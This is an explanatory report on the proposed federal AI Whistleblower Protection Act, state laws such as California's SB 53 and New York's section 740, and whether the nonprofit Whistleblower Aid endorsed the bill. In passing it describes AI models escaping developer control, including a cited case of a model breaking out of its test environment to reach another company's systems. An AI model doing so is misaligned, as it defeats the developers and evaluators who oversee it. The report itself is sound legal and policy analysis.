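# Whistleblower Aid and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

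## Who is Whistleblower Aid, and what protects AI workers who report dangers today?

Members of Congress introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, as S. 1792 in the Senate and H.R. 3460 in the House. The bill would bar employers from firing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or otherwise punishing workers for reporting dangers from AI, lapses in the security of AI technology, or AI-related violations of federal law. Accounts of the bill usually list Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit law firm in Washington, D.C., as an endorser. The main question here is the firm's actual position on the bill.

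### The firm

John Tye and Mark Zaid founded Whistleblower Aid in 2017. Tye was a section chief for Internet freedom at the State Department until 2014. That year, with Zaid as his lawyer, he took his concerns about government surveillance to an inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees, then published an editorial that the government had cleared in advance. The firm also uses lawful channels. It tells prospective clients never to send it classified information and directs people who have such information to investigators with security clearances.

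Libby Liu, a former president of Radio Free Asia, has been chief executive since April 2021. Andrew Bakaj, a former intelligence officer, is chief legal counsel, and Naomi Seligman is chief strategy officer. Tye remains on the board, according to Whistleblower Aid's website.

Whistleblower Aid charges clients nothing except a small share of any award they win from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays for tips about securities violations. The rest of its funding comes from foundations and public donations. The Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder, gave $150,000 in 2020. The organization is small, taking in about $1.36 million and spending about $2.14 million in 2024.

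AIWI's *Whistleblower Aid*, a profile in the AI Whistleblower Initiative's directory of help for AI insiders, lists legal advice, technical help with evidence, security, media support and psychological support among the firm's services. It lists no financial support. An older version of the firm's website, Whistleblower Aid's *Our Services*, mentioned possible temporary rent or mortgage help for clients who lost their jobs, so either the firm has dropped this or the directory omits it. The older page also listed advocacy for stronger whistleblower laws as part of the firm's work.

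Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, is Whistleblower Aid's best-known client. She contacted the firm shortly after downloading thousands of internal company files, and in 2021 it helped her release them, arranged congressional hearings and coordinated coverage with The Wall Street Journal and 60 Minutes. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, alleged that the company's security practices were reckless and negligent. The firm and its co-counsel, Katz Banks Kumin, submitted his disclosures to the SEC, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and committees of Congress. More recently, the firm has represented Daniel Berulis, who alleges that the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency took sensitive data from the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles disputes between employers and unions. AIWI reports that Berulis has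 since faced physical intimidation.

AIWI estimates that about half of the firm's cases come from the technology sector. The profile lists Facebook, Twitter and Airbnb as employers of past clients, but no company whose main business is building AI models. This is only weak evidence that the firm has had no clients from such companies, since some clients stay anonymous and attorney-client privilege prevents the firm from naming anyone without consent. For AI cases, the firm plans to consult outside experts through a service called Third Opinion.

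The profile lists the firm's lawyers as licensed in the District of Columbia, Maryland, New York and Connecticut, but not in California, where many of the largest AI companies are based. The firm will take cases without clear law-breaking if the public interest is significant, but it turns away cases in which nobody suspects any law-breaking. That may exclude some of the dangers AI workers most want to report.

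### What federal law covers

No single federal law protects whistleblowers across the private sector. Congress has passed separate laws for different groups of workers and kinds of wrongdoing. Whether a report is a protected disclosure (one for which the law forbids retaliation) depends on which of these laws, if any, applies.

The Whistleblower Protection Act protects federal employees who report broken laws or substantial and specific dangers to the public. A government scientist who warns of a dangerous AI model therefore has a kind of protection that the private-sector engineer who built it lacks. A separate statute protects railroad workers who report hazardous safety conditions, but there is no equivalent for AI workers.

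The laws that AI company employees can use are mostly securities laws. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules, as the whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg explain in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). Both work at Katz Banks Kumin, Whistleblower Aid's co-counsel in the Zatko case. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report securities violations to the SEC and lets the agency pay them. In *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto points AI workers to that program and a similar one at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

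These programs can be powerful. By mid-2025, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to at least 444 whistleblowers. But an AI worker has to connect the danger to a possible securities violation, such as a company misleading its investors about safety. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, noted reduced enforcement by the SEC and the Justice Department and lower awards, although it found that regulators still gave priority to AI-related conduct.

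Workers are harder to protect when they report a danger that breaks no law. Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI give an example in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025). A company trains a leading model, and a routine internal test shows that users can get around its safeguards with a little effort and make it plan and carry out cyberattacks. The evaluators expect such attacks to cripple infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to keep up with competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to defeat, releases the model, and misrepresents the test results in public. A prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but before one it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. An employee who took the results to a government agency in confidence might therefore have had no remedy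 if the company fired them.

Bullock and Arnold published their example in June 2025, before California passed its AI statute, and it is a useful test of what the states have done since.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

The gap became a public issue in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements. The non-disparagement terms would have barred them from ever criticizing the company, even on the basis of public facts. Employees who refused to sign stood to lose vested equity, meaning company shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused.

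OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the provisions. A few weeks later, thirteen current and former AI workers, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind among others, published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about serious risks from AI. They wrote that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity," and that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

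OpenAI whistleblowers also filed a complaint with the SEC, and on July 22 five senators wrote to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, to demand information, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, sent Altman a separate letter.

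OpenAI's promise applied only to OpenAI and didn't change the law that had allowed the contracts. Bullock and Arnold think a court might well refuse to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower. Even so, the threat of a lawsuit can be enough to keep someone quiet.

### California

California already had a general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. It protects any employee who tells a government agency, or someone with authority over them, about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. It does not cover contractors or reports of dangers that break no law.

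Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a California law specific to AI, on September 29, 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). It took effect at the start of 2026. The law applies to "frontier developers," companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and none may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

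SB 53 also protects a "covered employee," someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That person may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The report must concern either a breach of SB 53's requirements or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk."

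The definition of that last term is demanding. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the legislature's analysis of the final amendments, gives it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

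- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The employee in Bullock and Arnold's example would probably fail this test. Tens of millions of dollars is far below a billion, and although a blackout could injure many people, the employee would need reasonable cause to believe that it would. The attacks also start with a human user, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a later analysis from the same institute, interprets the statute as excluding any cyberattack that a person directs, however large.

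The employee has another possible route to protection. If the company's public misstatements concerned catastrophic risk or its compliance with its own published framework, they would violate SB 53, and section 1102.5 would then protect any employee who reported them to the authorities. That protection would cover reporting the misstatements, but perhaps not reporting the danger itself. Ronickher and Rothberg write that SB 53 protects only reports of catastrophic risk, but the enacted clause, in Counsel Stack's copy, also lists violations of the Act's other requirements.

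Some parts of SB 53 respond directly to the events of 2024. The law forbids frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. The larger companies must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and brief their boards every quarter.

Its reach is narrow, though. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions during the final amendments, although AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behavior. It is also unclear how many employees count as "covered". LawAI thinks the term could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and says a court may have to decide. As of January 26, 2026, LawAI knew of only two companies above the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI, and only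 OpenAI also met the revenue test.

Lawyers disagree about what a worker could recover. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. LawAI expects the real deterrent to be a lawsuit by the worker, who could win damages and a court order. Ronickher and Rothberg object that SB 53, unlike other California whistleblower laws, does not expressly authorize compensation for lost income or emotional distress. If they are right, a researcher who gives up a well-paid job has little assurance of recovering that income.

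### New York

New York's protection is broader and isn't specific to AI. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*) covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It protects a worker who tells a supervisor or a public body about a practice that the worker reasonably believes is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety." The law sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount for that danger. Public bodies include Congress, courts, regulators and police, but not the press.

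A worker who wants to go to a public body must normally tell a supervisor first and allow a reasonable chance to correct the problem. The statute waives this step in several situations, including when the danger is imminent and serious, when the worker reasonably fears that the employer will destroy evidence, and when the supervisor already knows about the problem and will not act. The last situation closely fits Bullock and Arnold's example, and an employee there would have a good claim under section 740. A worker who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court may order reinstatement, lost pay, attorney's fees and, where the employer acted willfully or maliciously, punitive damages.

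These protections still have gaps. A foreign government's theft of a model, for instance, is not obviously a danger to public health or safety. Section 740 also does little for workers whose jobs fall under California law.

In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James issued an alert inviting anyone with inside knowledge of unsafe or illegal AI development to use her office's whistleblower portal, anonymously if they wished, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Clark (2026), in *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out*, also described the state as actively soliciting complaints. The office had launched the portal in October 2019 for complaints of every kind, according to Maimin and McGee's *New York Attorney General's Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal* (2019). In November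 2026, the attorney general also set up a unit to protect residents from AI harms, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026).

The timing has to do with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents quickly, and James will be able to sue those that do not. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The main effect for workers may be indirect. Section 740 already protects reports of illegal conduct, and once the duties are law, those will include reports that a company has breached them.

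A portal lets workers submit reports, but it does not require anyone to act on them. The powers that James's office cited in its alert all depend on someone having broken a law, whether the RAISE Act, the state's data-security statute or federal computer-crime law. LawAI sees the same weakness in California, where the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that is legal.

In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order intended to block states from regulating AI, and Ronickher and Rothberg expected California and other states to fight it in court. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the obvious targets. Section 740 is presumably safer because it is an ordinary employment law that doesn't mention AI.

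## What would the Act do for a worker at an AI company?

The Act would give workers in every state a federal remedy if an employer punished them for reporting a danger from AI, including some dangers that are not illegal. It would require companies only to refrain from retaliation, not to test their models or publish safety plans. Bullock and Arnold count this light burden among the bill's strengths and write that the bill meets almost all the criteria they had set for such a law.

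The most detailed criticism comes from supporters. In their paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to pass the bill but propose a long list of amendments. They wrote the paper for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank.

### Whom the bill protects

The Senate text of U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) protects current and former employees and independent contractors, whom it calls "covered individuals." Unlike SB 53, it sets no computing threshold and does not require the worker's job to involve safety.

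Under the bill, an employer is anyone in commerce who pays a covered individual for work, which includes banks and hospitals that use AI as well as companies that build it. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, warned in June 2025 that the bill would apply to just about any AI system. It expected complaints about biased algorithms, weak safeguards and "other subjective concerns," and suggested that industry groups might want to comment on whether the law should cover employers that only use AI. The bill's text supports the firm's reading, because it excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors and map navigation, but otherwise defines AI very broadly.

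Outside testers would get less protection. AI companies often let independent organizations test a model before release, sometimes without paying them. Gitau and colleagues point out that a researcher at such an organization does not work for the AI company, so the bill would not stop the company from retaliating. The testing organization could not fire the researcher for reporting the AI company, because the bill does not require the reported danger to come from the worker's own employer. But the AI company could still cut off the organization's access to its models.

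Unpaid academics and invited testers are in an even weaker position. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that a company can suspend their accounts under its terms of service. The proposed amendment would protect anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. There is some precedent for protecting people who are not on a company's payroll. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of a public company's contractors.

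### What a worker could report

The bill covers two kinds of information. The first is an "AI security vulnerability", which is any lapse in security that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology, by theft or otherwise. Technology is emerging if it matches or exceeds the state of the art at the time. A worker could therefore report that a company was guarding its newest model poorly, whether or not the lapse broke a law. That would fill the gap New York's statute leaves on model theft.

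An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security. Bullock and Arnold consider the protection for reporting dangers the most important part of the bill. They expect the words "substantial and specific" to exclude highly speculative fears about the future.

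Gitau and colleagues want to delete the words about the company's response, so that the bill would protect any report of a substantial and specific danger, as the law for federal employees does. They say the wording has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and that courts would need years to settle what counts as an appropriate response. During that time, a company could use any response, however cosmetic, as a defense.

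The bill protects reports of conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" is an AI violation, so Bullock and Arnold overstate the problem when they also argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response. In their example of the model that could carry out cyberattacks, the employee would need only a reasonable belief that the added safeguards were inadequate.

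The wording is a bigger problem for someone who reports a danger as soon as they find it. If the company has not yet had time to respond, the worker will find it hard to argue that the company failed to respond appropriately. A literal reading of the clause could leave the earliest warnings unprotected, even those made to a supervisor.

Courts and regulators have already interpreted the phrase "reasonably believes" in other laws. The Labor Department explained its interpretation in an interim rule (Federal Register, 2025) on the Anti-Money Laundering Act, whose whistleblower provisions closely resemble the AI bill's. The worker must actually believe that there is a violation, and the belief must be reasonable for someone with the same training and experience. A worker who makes a reasonable mistake is still protected.

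Sincerity alone would not satisfy the test, although some supporters describe it more loosely. The National Whistleblower Center's campaign page, *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, presents it as a matter of good faith. The objective half of the test partly addresses Fisher Phillips's worry about subjective complaints.

The part of the definition about breaking the law covers only federal law. A worker who reported that a company had broken SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act would have no federal claim unless the report also concerned a security lapse or a substantial danger. Gitau and colleagues would add state AI laws to the definition because states are legislating faster than Congress, though they accept that this would complicate legal doctrine. State whistleblower laws might still help such a worker, but the AI bill, unlike the Anti-Money Laundering Act, has no clause expressly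 preserving state remedies.

In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Princeton researcher Sophie Luskin argues that the Act should also protect reports that a company has broken its own safety rules. She cites OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024 and says such a clause would have covered many of the concerns that employees have taken to the press. However, the clause would protect only employees who took their concerns to a recipient named in the bill.

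### Who could receive the report

A worker could report to a regulatory official, the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor or anyone else at the company they reasonably believe has the authority to investigate or fix the problem, but they would not have to report internally first. The bill also protects workers who start, testify in or assist an official investigation. It does not expressly protect someone who refuses an unlawful order or helps a colleague make a report, and the amendments would add both protections.

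The bill refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" but, unlike the Anti-Money Laundering Act, doesn't include the word "federal." A court might therefore decide that the bill covers a report to a state agency. Gitau and colleagues would remove the doubt by naming state regulators and attorneys general.

The bill does not create a hotline or an office to receive reports. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an earlier guide from Bullock and Arnold's institute, LawAI, recommended one, partly because a secure government channel could ease companies' fears about trade secrets.

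The bill also protects only a "lawful act," which may not include disclosing trade secrets. As LawAI explains, federal law gives immunity for disclosing trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A report about a danger that breaks no law may fall outside that immunity, which the bill does not extend. A company could then argue that a researcher who gave an agency confidential test results had acted unlawfully and so had no protection.

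The list of recipients does not include journalists or the public. The "right to warn" letter of 2024, for example, would not have been a protected disclosure. Gitau and colleagues would protect workers who go public in any of three situations:

- they have already reported the problem and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time;
- they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent and serious;
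- they reasonably believe that official channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or hidden evidence.

They acknowledge that letting employees go directly to the public would be new in the United States. LawAI warns that an overly broad law could let companies obtain rivals' secrets by hiring their staff, and that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. The amendment excludes classified information from public disclosure, but not trade secrets or hazardous technical details.

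### What employers could not do

The Act would ban retaliation by firing, blacklisting, suspension, harassment or discrimination "in any other manner" in the terms of someone's work. The ban would still apply after the person leaves the company.

Many AI workers hold visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship. Gitau and colleagues say that the bill does not address immigration status, though its general wording may cover some immigration-related threats. The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) counts reporting an employee to the immigration authorities as retaliation under the aviation whistleblower law whose procedures the bill borrows.

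A sponsored worker who loses a job may also lose the right to stay in the country, and a ruling on the complaint many months later could come too late. The proposed amendment would treat withdrawing sponsorship in response to a report as retaliation. If the worker made a credible case, the government would have to grant permission to work and suspend deportation for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending.

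### From complaint to court

Before going to court, a worker would have to file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor under section 42121(b) of title 49, part of the aviation law. The bill itself sets no deadline for the complaint, but under the aviation procedure a worker has 90 days from when the employer has made and communicated the decision the worker is complaining about, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for the Handling of Discrimination Complaints* (2003).

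OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024) also lists a filing deadline of 90 days for the Anti-Money Laundering Act, which uses the same procedure, but 180 days for Sarbanes-Oxley. OSHA can excuse a late complaint in limited circumstances, such as when the worker filed on time with the wrong agency.

The worker must first present evidence that the report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment, meaning that it affected the decision, alone or with other factors. A firing soon after the report normally satisfies this test. OSHA notifies the employer, which has 20 days to respond. If the employer shows by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing without the report, the investigation ends.

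The same standards apply at a later hearing, except that the worker must prove that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The worker does not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate, as the Supreme Court held in a Sarbanes-Oxley case, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Gitau and colleagues propose that the law also presume retaliation whenever the punishment comes within 90 days of the report, unless the employer can rebut this.

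The regulation gives OSHA 60 days from the complaint to issue findings. If it finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, it can order the employer to take the worker back. That order takes effect immediately, even if the employer objects and requests a hearing before an administrative law judge.

The amendments would adopt a California rule that lets the state's Labor Commissioner ask a court for a temporary order after finding reasonable cause to believe that an employer has broken the law. The order is meant to protect the worker's position during the case. The argument for it is that the bill gives relief only to workers who have already won, but this overlooks the preliminary orders available under the borrowed procedure. Those orders may not be dependable, though. The Labor Department says in the Federal Register that courts can enforce preliminary reinstatement,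 but it also cites rulings to the contrary. The aviation regulation also rules out preliminary reinstatement when the employer establishes that the worker is a security risk, and an AI company might well say that about a researcher with access to its models.

If the Secretary has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker did not cause the delay in bad faith, the worker may sue in federal district court. Either side can have a jury trial. Waiting too long after day 180 could lose the worker this option, because the Labor Department's position under the Anti-Money Laundering Act is that a worker can no longer start a district court case once the department has issued a final decision, even a late one. The losing side could still appeal that decision to a federal court of appeals.

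The bill also limits when a worker can sue, but its wording is ambiguous. It bars a suit more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the worker knew, or should have known, the important facts. It also bars any suit after ten years. Taken literally, the earlier of the first two deadlines would apply, but then a worker could never sue after six years and the ten-year limit would be pointless. Gitau and colleagues instead read the clause as applying the later of the two deadlines.

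If a former employee discovers after five years that a company has blacklisted them, they would have one more year to sue on the literal reading and three more on the other. Someone who knew the facts on the day they were fired would have three years on the literal reading and six on the other.

The 90-day deadline applies under either reading, because a worker must file a complaint with the Labor Department before suing. The National Whistleblower Center says workers would have at least three years to file a claim, which it considers enough time to find a new job before a public dispute with the old employer, but that period applies only to the lawsuit. A worker who waited three years to file the initial complaint would normally lose the right to sue as well.

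### What a worker could recover

Imagine a researcher who earns $300,000 a year. She tells a federal agency about a substantial and specific danger that breaks no law and that her company has largely ignored. The company fires her for it, and she is out of work for ten months before she wins her case and gets her job back.

If a worker lost $250,000 in pay, the bill would require the company to pay her double that amount, $500,000, plus interest. The company would also have to restore her seniority and pay compensatory damages, including her legal costs and reasonable attorney's fees. The Anti-Money Laundering Act uses the same wording, which the Labor Department interprets to allow damages for emotional distress.

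Earnings from another job would reduce the award. If she had earned $60,000 from temporary work during those ten months, her back pay would fall to $190,000 and the doubled amount to $380,000. This assumes the deduction comes before the doubling, as the bill's phrase "back pay otherwise owed" suggests.

Company shares could matter more than salary. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If the researcher in the example had also been due $250,000 in shares during the ten months, counting them as back pay would raise the award from $500,000 to $1 million.

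It is uncertain whether a court would let a worker recover lost equity. Gitau and colleagues think the text probably allows recovery of both vested and unvested equity, but they warn that courts have treated such losses as speculative. They cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a court held that stock options are not wages. Sayidali and colleagues add that shares in a private company are hard to value and that employees often depend on the company for a chance to sell them. The proposed amendment would expressly include equity in double back pay.

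The bill offers whistleblowers no punitive damages or rewards. The National Whistleblower Center argues that double back pay serves much the same purpose as punitive damages and spares workers the very difficult task of proving that they deserve them. But $500,000 is a small deterrent for a leading AI company.

Gitau and colleagues propose letting the Labor Department fine an organization up to 1 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine per violation would be $50 million, or 100 times the researcher's doubled back pay. They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime, with prison terms of up to five years in the most serious cases. Penalties this large would probably make the bill harder to pass, since part of its appeal is that it places little burden on companies.

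### Contracts that silence workers

No contract or company policy could waive or alter the rights in the bill. A company could not use a nondisclosure agreement to defeat a retaliation claim, or require a worker to go through arbitration or mediation before seeking relief. Bullock and Arnold welcome this as a clear answer to the uncertainty that the OpenAI exit agreements exposed.

The Act would have solved only part of that problem. Under the bill, a non-disparagement agreement could not take away a worker's protection for reporting to Congress or a regulator. But the bill creates no right to criticize a company in public, so a promise not to criticize one would be as enforceable as it is now. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity because he refused to sign an agreement. The ban on retaliation might not have helped him, because he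 was not being punished for reporting to the government.

The bill also doesn't forbid companies to write such contracts. Gitau and colleagues propose making it illegal to impede or discourage protected reports, following SEC Rule 21F-17. An agreement that restricts reports to the SEC can violate that rule even if it doesn't silence anyone. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, one of which led to an $18 million penalty.

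Supporters of this change cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that broad agreements discourage reporting even when they cannot be enforced, because employees do not know the agreements are unenforceable. LawAI had considered both approaches in its guide and thought that making the agreements unenforceable would be less controversial than banning them.

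## Has Whistleblower Aid endorsed the bill, and which groups support it?

Whistleblower Aid's endorsement of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act is unconfirmed. No first-hand statement of support has turned up from the firm or from Liu, Bakaj, Seligman or Tye. The firm is also missing from the three public lists of supporters: the sponsors' 2025 list and two coalition letters dated June 10 and December 2, 2025.

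None of this shows that the firm opposes the bill. Perhaps nobody asked it to sign, or it endorsed the bill in a separate statement. The Signals Network, another nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, signed the June letter and also announced its endorsement in *TSN Supports Bipartisan Legislation to Protect AI Whistleblowers*. A similar notice from Whistleblower Aid would settle whether it endorses the bill.

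The firm's work for the technology whistleblowers Haugen and Zatko makes its support for the Act plausible but is not an endorsement. People may also have confused the firm with the National Whistleblower Center, Whistleblowers of America or the law firm Whistleblower Partners, which have similar names and have all signed letters supporting the Act.

The closest thing to a statement from Whistleblower Aid's associates comes from Ronickher and Rothberg, lawyers at the firm that was its co-counsel in the Zatko case. Writing in Bloomberg Government in January 2026, they called for "deliberate federal intervention" and compared the bill's remedies favorably with California's, but they were not speaking for Whistleblower Aid.

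### What the firm has said about AI

Whistleblower Aid's profile in the AIWI directory explains in one sentence that the firm cares about AI whistleblowing because AI is "a critical technology that deserves the public's eye," in line with the firm's mission. The profile does not mention the Act or any other AI legislation. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) refers readers to the same directory for pro bono lawyers who handle AI cases. The listing therefore suggests that the firm wants AI clients, but not that it shares AIWI's views on the law.

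The profile is unclear about whether the firm would help someone report a danger that involves no law-breaking. Its invitation to people with evidence of "legal violations, corruption, or threats to public safety" suggests that a danger alone might be enough. But it also excludes cases with no suspected law-breaking, defined in parentheses as "pure public disclosure."

Perhaps the firm requires a suspicion of illegality but not proof. Or perhaps it excludes only people who want to go public about lawful conduct, and might still help a worker report a danger to a regulator when no law has been broken.

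This matters because the bill's main innovation is to protect reports of dangers that break no law. Sayidali and colleagues give a recent example, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An employee who had warned a government agency beforehand might have had good reason to fear a substantial and specific danger without being able to name a law that the company was breaking.

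If Whistleblower Aid requires suspected law-breaking, it might today turn away an employee who reports a legal danger. The Act could change this, because a company that fired the employee for a protected disclosure would be breaking federal law. Whistleblower Aid could then pursue an ordinary retaliation claim, even if the original danger was legal.

### The supporters and their arguments

The bill's sponsors named six endorsers in a June 2 press release from Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Three work on whistleblowing: the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and The Anti-Fraud Coalition. The others work on AI policy: the Center for AI Policy, Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

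Twenty-two groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the committee with jurisdiction over the bill, on June 10. All the original endorsers signed the letter except the Center for AI Policy. The table sorts the signers by main area of work.

| Kind of group | Signers of the June 2025 letter |
|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | Government Accountability Project, National Whistleblower Center, Psst.org, The Anti-Fraud Coalition, The Signals Network |
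| AI policy and safety | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI, Secure AI Project |
| Consumer protection, digital rights and technology accountability | Center for Democracy & Technology, Center for Humane Technology, Demand Progress, National Consumers League, Public Knowledge, The Tech Oversight Project |
| Young people and social media | Center for Youth and AI, Design It For Us Coalition, NoSo November, Young People's Alliance |
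| Labor | National Employment Law Project, Working Partnerships USA |
| Other | CoFund, National Decency Coalition |

The signers argued that insiders, not regulators, have consistently been among the first to warn about new technologies, often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal." Senator Chuck Grassley quoted that passage when he welcomed the letter.

The whistleblower groups mostly present the bill as filling a gap in existing law. In *The Future of AI Regulation*, an article for the National Whistleblower Center, Smulison points out that workers in nuclear energy and aviation have clear statutory protection that AI workers lack. The center has made the bill a central policy priority, and it argues on its campaign page that protecting internal reports would also help employers by strengthening their risk management. Jacklyn DeMar, who heads The Anti-Fraud Coalition, emphasizes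 investor protection, although existing law already covers many of the reports that matter to investors.

The AI policy groups are more concerned with keeping the government informed. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said that federal officials need accurate information about AI's dangers while the technology is moving faster than many institutions. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI wanted regulators to hear about national security concerns before those concerns led to preventable harm.

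Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called whistleblowers an "early warning alarm system" and said that some technology companies might want to take out its battery. In *Tech Policy, Civil Society Coalition Endorses AI Whistleblower Bill*, MacKenzie also quotes him as saying that whistleblowers brought accountability to social media companies. Carson named no one there, but Haugen is the obvious example, so the case for the bill depends partly on Whistleblower Aid's work, whether or not the firm has endorsed it.

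Haugen and Kokotajlo spoke out without the Act, however, and nobody knows how many others stayed silent because they lacked its protection. Sayidali and colleagues answer that Congress should not wait to find out. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after Enron collapsed and Dodd-Frank after the 2008 financial crisis, when the damage had already happened.

They also describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. The case illustrates how hard retaliation is to prove, though it does not establish that retaliation occurred. If her objections counted as a protected disclosure, the Act's "contributing factor" test would make her case easier to prove.

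The consumer, youth and labor groups signed the joint letter, and neither Grassley's release nor MacKenzie's quotes any of them separately. The letter touches on their subjects, crediting former staff with revealing data on digital harms to young people and describing how fear of retaliation keeps employees quiet.

### Would supporters trade the Act for preemption?

By December 2025, some supporters were worried about what Congress might demand in return for the bill. Lawmakers were considering including preemption, a federal override of state laws on the same subject, in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. MacKenzie reports in *Whistleblower Community Calls on Congress to Reject AI Law Preemption* that the National Whistleblower Center organized a letter against preemption.

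Ten organizations and seven individuals signed Transparency International U.S.'s letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), and sent it to the leaders of both parties in Congress. All five whistleblower groups that signed the June letter also signed this one. The five new organizations were Transparency International U.S., Whistleblowers of America, Whistleblower Partners, the Enabled Emissions Campaign and ExposeFacts' whistleblower program. Together, the three lists contain 28 different organizations.

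The individual signers were Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, Nathan Labenz, Todor Mihaylov Markov, Tyler Whitmer, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

The signers said that they strongly supported the Act but would oppose any deal that traded it for preemption. They gave three reasons why preemption would hurt whistleblowers:

- State AI laws define much of what an employee can report, so removing them would leave fewer violations to report.
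- Many states protect workers who report violations of state law, and courts in 47 states recognize some protection for workers whose dismissal would offend public policy. Those protections would mean little for AI workers if the underlying AI laws disappeared.
- Preemption would also remove laws such as SB 53, which protects some reports of catastrophic risk even when no one has broken the law.

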